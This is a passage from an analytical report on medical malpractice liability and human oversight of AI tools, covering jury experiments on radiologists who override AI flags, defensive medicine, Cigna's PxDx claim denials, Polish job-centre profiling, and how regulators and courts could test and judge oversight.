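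The German physicians' answers are relevant because German courts have no malpractice juries. A judge decides, usually after appointing an independent medical expert whose opinion is often decisive. The physicians in the survey were more lenient than the American public, but they too gave a lower rating to the colleague who rejected standard advice (5.31 against 6.03). Replacing jurors with doctors therefore doesn't remove the penalty, but it may make the penalty matter less. Even 5.31 is well above the middle of the scale, so the physicians tended to agree that a careful colleague could have made that decision. However, they were not court experts and had no case file to study. The survey also doesn't show how judges would treat their opinions, or what happens in other European countries.

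### From a survey to a verdict

The differences between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages. Participants read a short summary that left no doubt that the radiologist had been wrong and the patient had suffered. In a real trial, a defence expert might show jurors the scan and explain why the bleed was hard to see. Tobia and colleagues point out that each side would normally bring its own expert, and nobody knows whether jurors would favour the expert who agreed with the AI.

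The radiology participants also answered only a question about breach, and a patient who proves breach can still lose on causation. In the dose surveys, Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute.

Real jurors deliberate, which could make the penalty larger. If twelve jurors form their first opinions independently and each has a 72.9% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will side with the patient about 92% of the time. If each juror's chance is 50%, that happens only 39% of the time. So if the first majority usually prevailed, deliberation would widen the gap from 23 percentage points for individual jurors to more than 50 for juries. But one juror who has worked with unreliable software might persuade several others, which could make the penalty smaller.

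Tobia and colleagues note that many more malpractice claims settle than reach a jury, but argue that the likely verdict still matters because lawyers consider it when they negotiate. If a correct AI flag makes a loss at trial more likely, the hospital will probably pay more to settle.

A real jury may also have to divide blame among several defendants, whereas these participants judged only the doctor. Bettelheim describes research at Johns Hopkins in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine, with 199 American participants and cases such as a harmful weight-loss plan and a loss of data. About a third of the participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system. After being told that an AI system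 can't legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to its user or to the victim.

This shift should matter most when a doctor follows an AI system that is wrong, because people can then assign the system's share of the blame to the doctor. When a doctor wrongly overrides the system, the system made no error, so there is no such share to shift. The shift may therefore narrow the difference in blame between the two mistakes, though nobody has tested this in a medical case.

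### What doctors expect to happen

Radiologists deciding whether to reject a flag don't know what a jury would do, so their beliefs about juries matter too. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national American practice and had access to a commercial bleed detector. About 32% agreed that they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, while only 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Some of them might therefore go along with a flag they don't believe.

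Only 18.5% of the radiologists thought false alarms were acceptably rare, and 31% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. In their comments, many blamed the false alarms on calcification and image artifacts. Some flags also arrived late, and respondents worried about liability if one appeared after they had signed the report. One wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". A late flag can make it look as though the radiologist ignored a warning they never saw.

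The survey covered one product at one practice, and two-thirds of the radiologists did not agree that they felt vulnerable. It recorded only what they said, so it doesn't show that anyone changed a report out of fear.

Interviews with ten physicians about an AI tool that recommends drugs suggest that doctors fear liability for following AI as well as for disagreeing with it. According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten worried that doctors might rely on AI without thinking, which could be negligent. One also worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports that physicians saw AI as a possible new kind of advice giver and didn't know how a malpractice case would treat its advice. Leaving the decision out of the notes may not help much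 because, according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images.

### How sure an overseer has to be

A simple model, which uses some assumed numbers, illustrates how these pressures could change decisions. Suppose an overseer disagrees with an AI system and cares only about avoiding liability. Let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, after considering all the evidence, including the AI's output. Let *O* be the chance of liability after overriding a correct output, and *F* the chance of liability after following a wrong one. Suppose also that both mistakes do equal harm and lead to equal damages.

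Overriding creates liability only if the AI was right, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × O. Following the AI creates liability only if it was wrong, so its expected cost is p × F. Overriding is safer for the overseer if

(1 − p) × O < p × F

which is the same as

p > O / (O + F)

If O and F are equal, the threshold is 50%. The overseer then overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for patients if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

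Now suppose the AI system flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none. The NEJM AI experiment gives O = 0.729. No experiment has measured F for a radiologist who follows a false flag. We assume it is 0.05, because this mistake is hard for a patient to discover or prove. The threshold is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.05) = 0.94. A self-protecting radiologist will override the flag only if they are more than 94% sure it is wrong.

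Suppose the radiologist is 80% sure that the AI is wrong in each of 100 such cases, and is right in 80 of them. Overriding every flag harms 20 patients, and following every flag harms 80. But overriding leads to 20 × 0.729 = 14.6 findings of liability, compared with 80 × 0.05 = 4 for following. The radiologist therefore faces less liability by following the AI, even though this harms four times as many patients.

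The result reverses if the AI system gives an all-clear and the radiologist sees a bleed. Overriding now means reporting the bleed, and if the AI was right, the patient needlessly goes without t-PA. We again assume a 0.05 chance of liability for that mistake, so O = 0.05. If the radiologist follows the all-clear and the AI was wrong, both have missed a bleed, for which the experiment gives F = 0.50. The threshold is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 0.09, so the radiologist will override the AI if they think there is at least a 9% chance that it is wrong. The true threshold could be lower, because jurors might be harsher on a radiologist who suspected a bleed and then deferred to the AI than on one who never saw it.

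These cases are easier to compare if we ask how likely a bleed has to be before the radiologist reports one. Without AI, the chance of liability is 0.563 for a missed bleed, and we still assume it is 0.05 for a false alarm.

| What the AI system does | A self-protecting radiologist reports a bleed if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Flags a bleed | 6% |
| Nothing, because there is no AI | 8% |
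| Gives an all-clear | 9% |

The three thresholds are nearly the same. In this model, the radiologist reports almost any bleed they suspect, whatever the AI says. Their motive is the same whether this looks like deference to an AI that flagged a bleed or independence from one that didn't. The pressure therefore pushes the radiologist towards reporting a bleed much more than towards agreeing with the AI. A flag still affects the decision in another way, because a reasonable radiologist will think a bleed more likely after seeing the flag.

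The 94% figure depends on the assumed value of F. If F were 0.20, the threshold for overriding a flag would be 78%, and if it were 0.40, it would be 65%. The two inputs also aren't quite comparable. The assumed F of 0.05 allows for patients who never sue, whereas the O of 0.729 is the share of participants who sided with a patient whose case had already reached trial. If only one in ten patients harmed by a missed bleed ever obtained a verdict or settlement, O would be about 0.07, and the threshold would fall to 59%. It would return to 94% if F were also ten times smaller, because only the ratio between O and F matters. Nobody has measured that ratio for false flags. The dose surveys suggest that wrong overrides look worse than wrong deference, but by less than the factor of roughly fifteen that these inputs imply.

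Real radiologists also care about their patients. If a finding of liability weighs on the radiologist exactly as much as an injury to the patient, each mistake costs 1 for the injury plus O or F for the liability. The threshold for overriding becomes

(1 + O) / (2 + O + F)

which is 62% for a flag and 41% for an all-clear. Both are much closer to the 50% that would be best for patients. A conscientious radiologist would still follow some flags that are probably false, but only when the decision was fairly close.

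Unequal harm changes the thresholds too. If a wrong override of a flag does five times the harm of a wrong deference, as in the earlier example, patients want the radiologist to be at least 83% sure before overriding. If damages were proportional to harm, a radiologist concerned only with self-protection would wait until they were about 99% sure. Some caution about rejecting flags is therefore good for patients, and only the caution beyond the 83% threshold is a problem.

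### Defensive medicine

In the model, the radiologist has only two choices, but in practice they can often order another scan or ask a colleague. An extra test that settles the question removes most of the legal risk, and the patient or insurer pays for it. A radiologist trying to avoid liability would therefore order one in almost every disagreement with the AI, unless the delay could lead to a lawsuit, as it could with a stroke patient.

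Doctors practise *defensive medicine* when they provide care that adds little for the patient, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high" and that radiologists pass it on to patients through follow-up tests. But Learned Hand's formula implies that a cheap second reading with a decent chance of preventing a hemorrhage is good care rather than defensive medicine.

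Defensive medicine is hard to measure because nearly all American patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the military health system. Active-duty patients can't sue over treatment at a military facility, but other patients treated there can, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals. They also used base hospital closures, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview for *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the two researchers attributed much of the effect to fewer diagnostic tests.

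This is better evidence than asking doctors about their motives, and it suggests that the model exaggerates how much radiologists act to protect themselves. If removing the threat of a lawsuit altogether changes spending by only 5%, most treatment decisions can't depend on it. However, that figure is an average across all inpatient care, including many decisions where the doctor has little doubt about what to do. The effect could be much larger in close calls about diagnosis, where a radiologist and an AI system are likely to disagree.

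Doctors do seem to order scans defensively. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which doctors ordered 38% of the CT scans of trauma patients for defensive reasons. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them. If a scan costs $500, the hospital spends about $23,000 for each patient whose care changes ($500 / 0.022), which is good value if the scan prevents a disabling injury but poor value if it only confirms a minor fracture.

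Abolishing juries wouldn't solve the problem, because German doctors apparently worry about lawsuits even though a judge and a court-appointed expert would assess their work. In a survey of German general practitioners, *The influence of fears of perceived legal consequences on general practitioners' practice*, 38% named legal self-protection as a quite or very frequent reason for acting defensively. About 40% referred patients for unnecessary imaging at least once a month, though they also blamed a lack of time and pressure from patients.

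AI could add to defensive medicine by creating more disagreements to resolve. Suppose a hospital's bleed detector produces 400 flags a year and half of them are false, the same false discovery rate as in the NEJM AI experiment. At first the radiologists confidently dismiss 150 of the 200 false flags. After a patient sues one of them over a dismissed flag, they dismiss only 50 and order another scan for the rest. The lawsuit has then led to 100 extra scans a year, with no change in the software or the patients. Direct evidence of this is thin. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only three of the 65 radiologists commented that false flags led to extra consultations or second-guessing.

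The same pressure can arise outside radiology. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with AI in psychiatry, and one raised the example of software that flags a patient as a suicide risk. They explained that a screening result often needs a further assessment to verify it. A psychiatrist who talks to the patient, concludes that the flag is wrong and sends them home takes much the same legal risk as the radiologist. But a defensive psychiatrist could keep a healthy person in hospital, which burdens the patient far more than a second scan.

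## Whether required oversight becomes a formality

An overseer might accept a wrong output because they fear a lawsuit, or because they don't notice the error. If they don't notice it, the power to override doesn't help the patient or the loan applicant. *Formal oversight* exists on paper but doesn't change outcomes when the system is wrong. An organisation could assign an overseer, train them and give them an override button, and still have only formal oversight.

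### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests people can't.

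The research Green cites describes failures in opposite directions. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The evidence on judges is harder to interpret because a risk score leaves out some things a judge has to consider, though that hardly excuses the racial gap. If some officials trust algorithms too much and others too little, a general warning to be more sceptical won't help, because officials need to be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

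Effective oversight is difficult because an organisation usually buys a system that outperforms its staff, then asks them to catch its mistakes. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Common remedies also have a poor record. In some experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when they were wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

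But an overseer who is less accurate than the system can still improve on it by recognising some of its mistakes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scans.

Green also objects that oversight rules shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose and sold the system more responsible.

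Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

In one of Elish's examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators overrode an automatic safety system that had responded correctly. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining out, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor, though it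 also described systemic problems at the plant.

In principle, such operators fare better under negligence law than they did in the newspapers, because misleading instruments are a good defence. In practice, jurors may blame them anyway, as the newspapers did. An oversight mandate could make this worse, because it identifies a person whose job was to catch the error, even if nobody could have caught it.

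### Experiments on human review

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the broadest evidence since Green's article, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses on decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but gains on tasks that involved creating something and where the AI wasn't better.

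People can still do better with AI than without it, even if they do worse than the AI would alone. Suppose a loan officer is right 80% of the time, the software 90%, and the two together 86%. The lender does better with the software than without it, which matters when it is deciding whether to buy the software. But it would do better still if the officer stopped intervening, and that matters to a legislator deciding whether to require an officer.

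Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't follow from the comparison. If the software's accuracy rises to 95% and that of the officer and software together rises to 90%, the officer lowers accuracy by five percentage points instead of four, but the two together still make fewer mistakes than before. The finding does suggest that an overseer adds most when the AI is no better than the overseer. The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors using it fits this pattern.

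Figures on automation bias are easy to misread. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of the AI's mistakes, and it doesn't show whether AI made them less accurate. If clinicians made 100 errors without AI and 44 with it, and automation bias caused 20 of the 44, the share would still be 45.5%, even though AI had cut their errors by more than half.

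Oversight has also worked in some cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a tool that predicts the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from their home. Green cites an evaluation which found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They may have caught these errors because they had information about the family that the tool didn't use. If so, giving overseers their own evidence would matter more than explaining the algorithm to them.

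Green also cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A hospital could apply this by having radiologists read each scan before the AI's result appears. The jury experiment on double reading suggests that this could also make jurors more lenient toward a radiologist who is sued. Because it might both improve decisions and reduce liability, this approach seems worth the extra reading time, at least for scans where a mistake could be disabling.

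### Cigna's bulk denials

Some reviews fail simply because nobody gives the reviewer anything to review. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs a denial.

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. "We literally click and submit," one of the doctors said. Former employees said that the doctors didn't open the patients' files.

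Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also disputed that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

The denials were too fast for serious individual review, but their speed doesn't show how many were wrong. A simple matching rule might be right most of the time, but it was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, 28,500 of the 30,000 mistakes would go unchallenged.

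The motive seems to have been to save money. According to ProPublica, a conventional denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim carefully could have cost more than that.

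In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna to continue. The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The court held that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

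The ruling was a limited victory for the patients. The court has not found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims, because at that stage it had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true. It dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, also lost their other claims, because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not processed their requests and they offered none in reply. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition could go forward. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

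The case is still far from a verdict. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed taking until March 2027 to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

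The California ruling interprets what Cigna promised in its plans, so it doesn't establish that a nominal review is negligent. But it suggests that courts won't always accept a signature as proof that a person made the decision.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the software scored each answer or personal characteristic from 0 to 8 and assigned a profile based on the total. About 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in II and 33% in III. Profile II gave access to the widest range of programmes, so someone given the wrong profile could miss out on training or a subsidised job.

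The software was supposed to advise the clerk, who made the final decision. But HIIG reports that in practice many clerks treated the computer as the "definitive decision-maker", and that the rules made it difficult to change a profile. Other clerks used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

A count of formal overrides could miss this last group. GISWatch explains that frontline staff conducted the computer-based interview that supplied some of the data. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who knew which answer led to which profile might get the desired result without overriding the computer, and nobody could easily check that use of discretion. Unemployed people had even less chance of checking the result, because the scoring rules were confidential until a court ruling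 led to their publication.

Poland abolished the profiling system for other reasons, without a ruling on whether the clerks' oversight was real. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. The Tribunal ruled against the profiling on procedural data protection grounds, and the government later withdrew it.

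### Why a low override rate proves little

A regulator cannot tell from a low override rate alone whether oversight has become a formality. Three reviewers could each check 1,000 outputs and override ten of them, yet differ in how carefully they reviewed the outputs.

| Errors by the AI | What the reviewer overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 10 errors | 0 |
| 200 | 10 of the 200 errors | 190 |
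| 10 | 10 correct outputs | 20 |

All three have an override rate of 1%, but one is perfect, another is nearly useless, and the third doubles the number of errors.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but also overrides 3% of its correct outputs. Assume for simplicity that each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

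| In 1,000 cases | AI makes 20 errors | AI makes 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the reviewer misses | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer overrides | 29 (3% of 980) | 24 (3% of 800) |
| Errors after review | 39 | 124 |

With the less accurate AI, the reviewer cuts errors from 200 to 124. With the more accurate one, the same reviewer nearly doubles them, from 20 to 39, because there are few errors to catch and the reviewer wrongly changes some of the many correct outputs.

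We can calculate where review stops being useful. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

which is the same as

e > w / (c + w)

With c = 0.5 and w = 0.03, the break-even AI error rate is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, this reviewer makes things worse.

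Review can still be useful when the AI is good. Suppose the reviewer now overrides only when the mistake is fairly obvious. They catch fewer errors than before, only 40%, but they wrongly override just 0.5% of the correct outputs. If the AI makes 20 errors, the reviewer misses 12 and adds about 5, which leaves about 17 errors instead of the 20 there would be without review.

The break-even point also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If an uncorrected AI error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the original reviewer is worth having whenever the AI's error rate is above about 1.2%. If a wrong override does five times as much harm as an uncorrected error, as we assumed for a bleed flag, the break-even point is about 23%.

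A minimum override rate would be a particularly bad rule. If an AI made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the law required 50 overrides, at least 30 of those overrides would replace correct decisions. Even a reviewer who caught every AI error would leave 30 errors, more than the AI made alone. Green makes a related objection to guidance that expects people to disagree with an algorithm regularly. Green argues that if an algorithm needs that many overrides, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

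### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* places ways of testing compliance on a scale from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. Checklists are cheap, but a hospital could tick every box while its radiologists accept every false flag. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, similarly calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. An experiment would cost more, but it would measure what matters under the law, which is whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

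*Time per case* is the easiest thing to measure because software usually records it. It is useful for identifying the worst reviews, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But a long review isn't necessarily careful, and if regulators set a minimum time, staff can leave a file open while they do something else. Regulators should therefore use time to decide which organisations to look at more closely.

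*Planted errors* directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, as in the forced-error tests that Spain's AI agency recommends. These tests need a fairly large number of errors to give a precise estimate. If radiologists catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer, because an AI with a 2% error rate makes only about 100 errors in 5,000 cases.

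The test should also resemble ordinary work. A radiologist who knows that a quarter of the flags in a test are false will look harder than one who hasn't seen a false flag for a month. Mixing a few planted errors into the normal workload would be more realistic, but the hospital would need to remove them before they affected a patient.

Planted errors work badly where experts disagree about the right answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample, and experienced specialists can disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell. A regulator could plant only errors that a panel unanimously recognises, but the test would then omit the cases where oversight is hardest.

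The *accuracy of overrides* is the share of overrides that are right. In the example above, when the AI makes 20 errors, only 10 of the reviewer's 39 overrides (about 25%) are right. When the AI makes 200 errors, 100 of the reviewer's 124 overrides (about 81%) are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer helps whenever more than half of the overrides are right.

This measure is useful because a hospital can check it without reviewing every case. It could follow up each patient whose flag a radiologist rejected and see whether there was a bleed. Checking is harder in lending, because if an officer overrides a recommendation to approve a loan, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The measure also needs to be used with the catch rate, because a reviewer whose only override in a year is correct has a perfect record but catches almost no errors.

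*How to Test for Compliance* warns that experiments need expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. It suggests combining experiments with checklists, for instance by running an experiment only when a checklist gives an unclear answer. That would help small companies, but the organisations with the best paperwork may not have the best oversight, so there should also be a few random tests.

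### Why overseers go along with the machine

Even a good test of oversight doesn't show why oversight fails. Radiologists might accept most false flags for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

A radiologist who has seen 500 correct AI flags in a row can reasonably spend less time on the next one. Bauer argues that the ability to oversee a system decays when the system is good. Gitau similarly argues that pathologists may lose the skill to recognise AI mistakes as the software takes over routine samples. Neither offers data on how fast this happens. Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, but at some point it may be better to stop asking for a review that adds nothing.

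Workload is another explanation. If a hospital gives radiologists thirty seconds per scan, they may miss false flags that they would catch in three minutes. The hospital could test this fairly easily by giving some of them more time. Cigna is an extreme case, because its doctors would have needed both far more time and the patients' files.

Automation bias may remain even when overseers have enough time. To detect it, a researcher can compare how often radiologists report a nonexistent bleed with and without a false flag from the AI. If they make this mistake more often with the flag, requiring them to read the scan first without AI might help. But this comparison alone can't rule out that the radiologists know the flag is probably false and are afraid to reject it.

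Fear of liability should produce a different pattern of decisions from automation bias. A radiologist with automation bias would tend to accept the AI's false flags and false all-clears alike, while one who fears liability would accept false flags but reject many all-clears, because, as the model in the previous section suggests, missing a bleed is the mistake most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Accepting only the flags would not prove that a radiologist fears liability, since one who cares about patients may also consider a missed bleed worse.

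None of the studies described here isolates the effect of fear of liability on whether people accept advice from AI. The experiments that Green cites, the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and the MRI study concern how people perform with algorithms. The jury experiments measure only how harshly people judge a radiologist, and the survey of teleradiologists recorded only how they felt. The study of the American military health system does isolate the threat of a lawsuit, but it concerns how much care doctors provide.

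A suitable experiment would be fairly simple. Radiologists would first read scans without the AI and record their conclusions and confidence. They would then see the AI's output and write a final report. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half that they were protected from liability for a documented override, and the other half that the ordinary rules applied. Everything else, including the time available and the AI's accuracy, would be the same for both groups.

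Suppose each group read 100 falsely flagged scans and correctly found no bleed in 80 of them before seeing the AI's output. If the protected group's final reports were right on 70 scans and the other group's on 55, the AI's influence would have caused 10 additional errors even without the threat of a lawsuit, and fear of liability another 15. A legislator would need the second number before changing liability law to make oversight work. If it were close to zero, protecting radiologists from lawsuits might still be fair to them, but it would do little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

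## How courts can fit an oversight statute and negligence together

When a patient sues over a rejected AI flag, the judge has to decide how the oversight statute affects the negligence claim. Under the AI Act, both the statute and negligence law apply. According to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from an Austrian regulator, Article 26(3) leaves a deployer's other duties under EU and national law untouched. A hospital that complies with Article 26 therefore still owes its patients reasonable care.

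### Why one person can usually obey both

Article 14 requires that the radiologist be able to override the flag, and negligence law requires them to decide carefully whether to do so, so one person can normally obey both. Similarly, traffic law allows drivers to overtake, but a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is still negligent.

A court could still undermine the statute without contradicting it, by treating every wrong override as a breach of the standard of care. Only a radiologist who was certain of being right could then safely use the power. Legislators who require an override function must expect people to use it, and some will be wrong. Existing negligence doctrine doesn't require courts to treat every such error as a breach, so a judge can protect the power without changing the law.

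Obeying both the oversight statute and negligence law is harder if the overseer can't evaluate the system's output, or if reasonable care means following the system every time.

### When nobody can check the output

A hospital may buy software because it detects tumours from patterns that people can't see. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that clinicians can't verify such a finding with human senses, so the burden of the precaution in Learned Hand's formula "effectively approaches infinity". If a regulator requires the check anyway, Htin argues, merely operating the system becomes a "constructive breach of duty", because nobody can carry out the required check.

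This goes too far as an account of negligence law. Leaving out a precaution is reasonable if it is impossibly burdensome, and Htin notes that some people draw this conclusion. The problem is more serious when a statute requires the person's own judgment and negligence law also applies.

Suppose a bleed detector finds bleeds too faint for any radiologist to see, and 95% of its flags are right. A hypothetical statute, modelled on Arizona's insurance law, requires the radiologist to exercise independent judgment on every scan. If that means relying only on what they can see, they must report no bleed when the detector flags a scan that looks clear to them, and they will be wrong 95 times out of 100. A court could easily find that negligent, so the radiologist can't satisfy both the statute and negligence law.

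A court could avoid this result by interpreting "independent judgment" more broadly. The radiologist can't see the faint bleed, but can check whether the patient moved during the scan, whether the software was tested on this type of scanner, and whether the patient resembles the people in the validation studies. A radiologist who decides from these checks that the software is better evidence than their own eyes is still making a judgment. Doctors do something similar when they decide whether to believe a blood test's potassium result, since they can't see the potassium level themselves.

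If the statute's wording rules this out, the statute has to prevail, because courts can adjust the standard of care but can't rewrite legislation.

### When taking care means following every flag

Suppose a hospital loses a lawsuit over a rejected AI flag and then orders its radiologists to accept every flag. They still sign the reports, but they no longer decide anything. Withholding t-PA has a serious effect on a patient, so withholding it because of a flag may be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The hospital would then need one of the narrow exceptions for health data, such as consent, which a patient having a stroke may be unable to give.

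The hospital is subject to both rules because it is the controller under the GDPR and is liable for its radiologists' negligence. If a court held that reasonable care meant accepting every AI flag, the hospital could comply with both only if an exception to Article 22 applied.

The court can avoid this by requiring radiologists to accept a flag unless they have a good reason to reject it. Suppose the detector produces 1,000 flags. Under that duty, radiologists have to examine all 1,000 and might reject 15. If the duty were simply to accept flags, they would reject none and wouldn't need to look. The acceptance rates are close, at 98.5% and 100%, but a person assesses each case only under the first duty. Data protection regulators would probably accept that assessment as meaningful involvement, although the SCHUFA ruling leaves some doubt about how closely decisions can track a machine's output.

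### How American courts use statutes in negligence cases

*Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) identifies three doctrines that govern how statutes and regulations affect American tort claims. They cover the effect of violating a statute, the effect of complying with one, and the power of federal law to displace state claims. Geistfeld reports that many scholars consider these doctrines muddled, but their basic effect on the stroke case is fairly clear.

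Most states treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself (*negligence per se*). Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), another of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, this rule applies if the violation is unexcused, the statute aims to prevent the type of accident the violation caused, and the victim belongs to the class of people the statute protects.

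Suppose a state requires a radiologist to read every suspected stroke patient's scan before the hospital acts on an AI system's output. A radiologist accepts the system's incorrect flag without opening the scan, and a patient with a clot doesn't get t-PA. The statute exists to protect such patients from unchecked errors, so violating it establishes breach. The patient doesn't have to prove separately what a reasonable radiologist would have done, but still has to prove causation.

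A claim based on a breach of a statute can fail if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, waves washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens a statute required. The sheep's owner sued and lost because the statute was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals. For the same reason, a patient injured by a misread scan might be unable to rely on a privacy statute that requires human review to give people more control over their data.

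Section 15 of the Restatement lists five excuses, two of which could matter to an overseer. One covers people who took reasonable care in trying to comply, which might help a radiologist who tried to verify a bleed that nobody can see. The other applies if complying would have been more dangerous than violating the statute. For example, a statute might require two radiologists to approve every override. If the second is 40 minutes away and the patient urgently needs t-PA, the first could report alone and still have an excuse. But an excuse in a negligence case wouldn't necessarily stop a regulator from imposing a fine.

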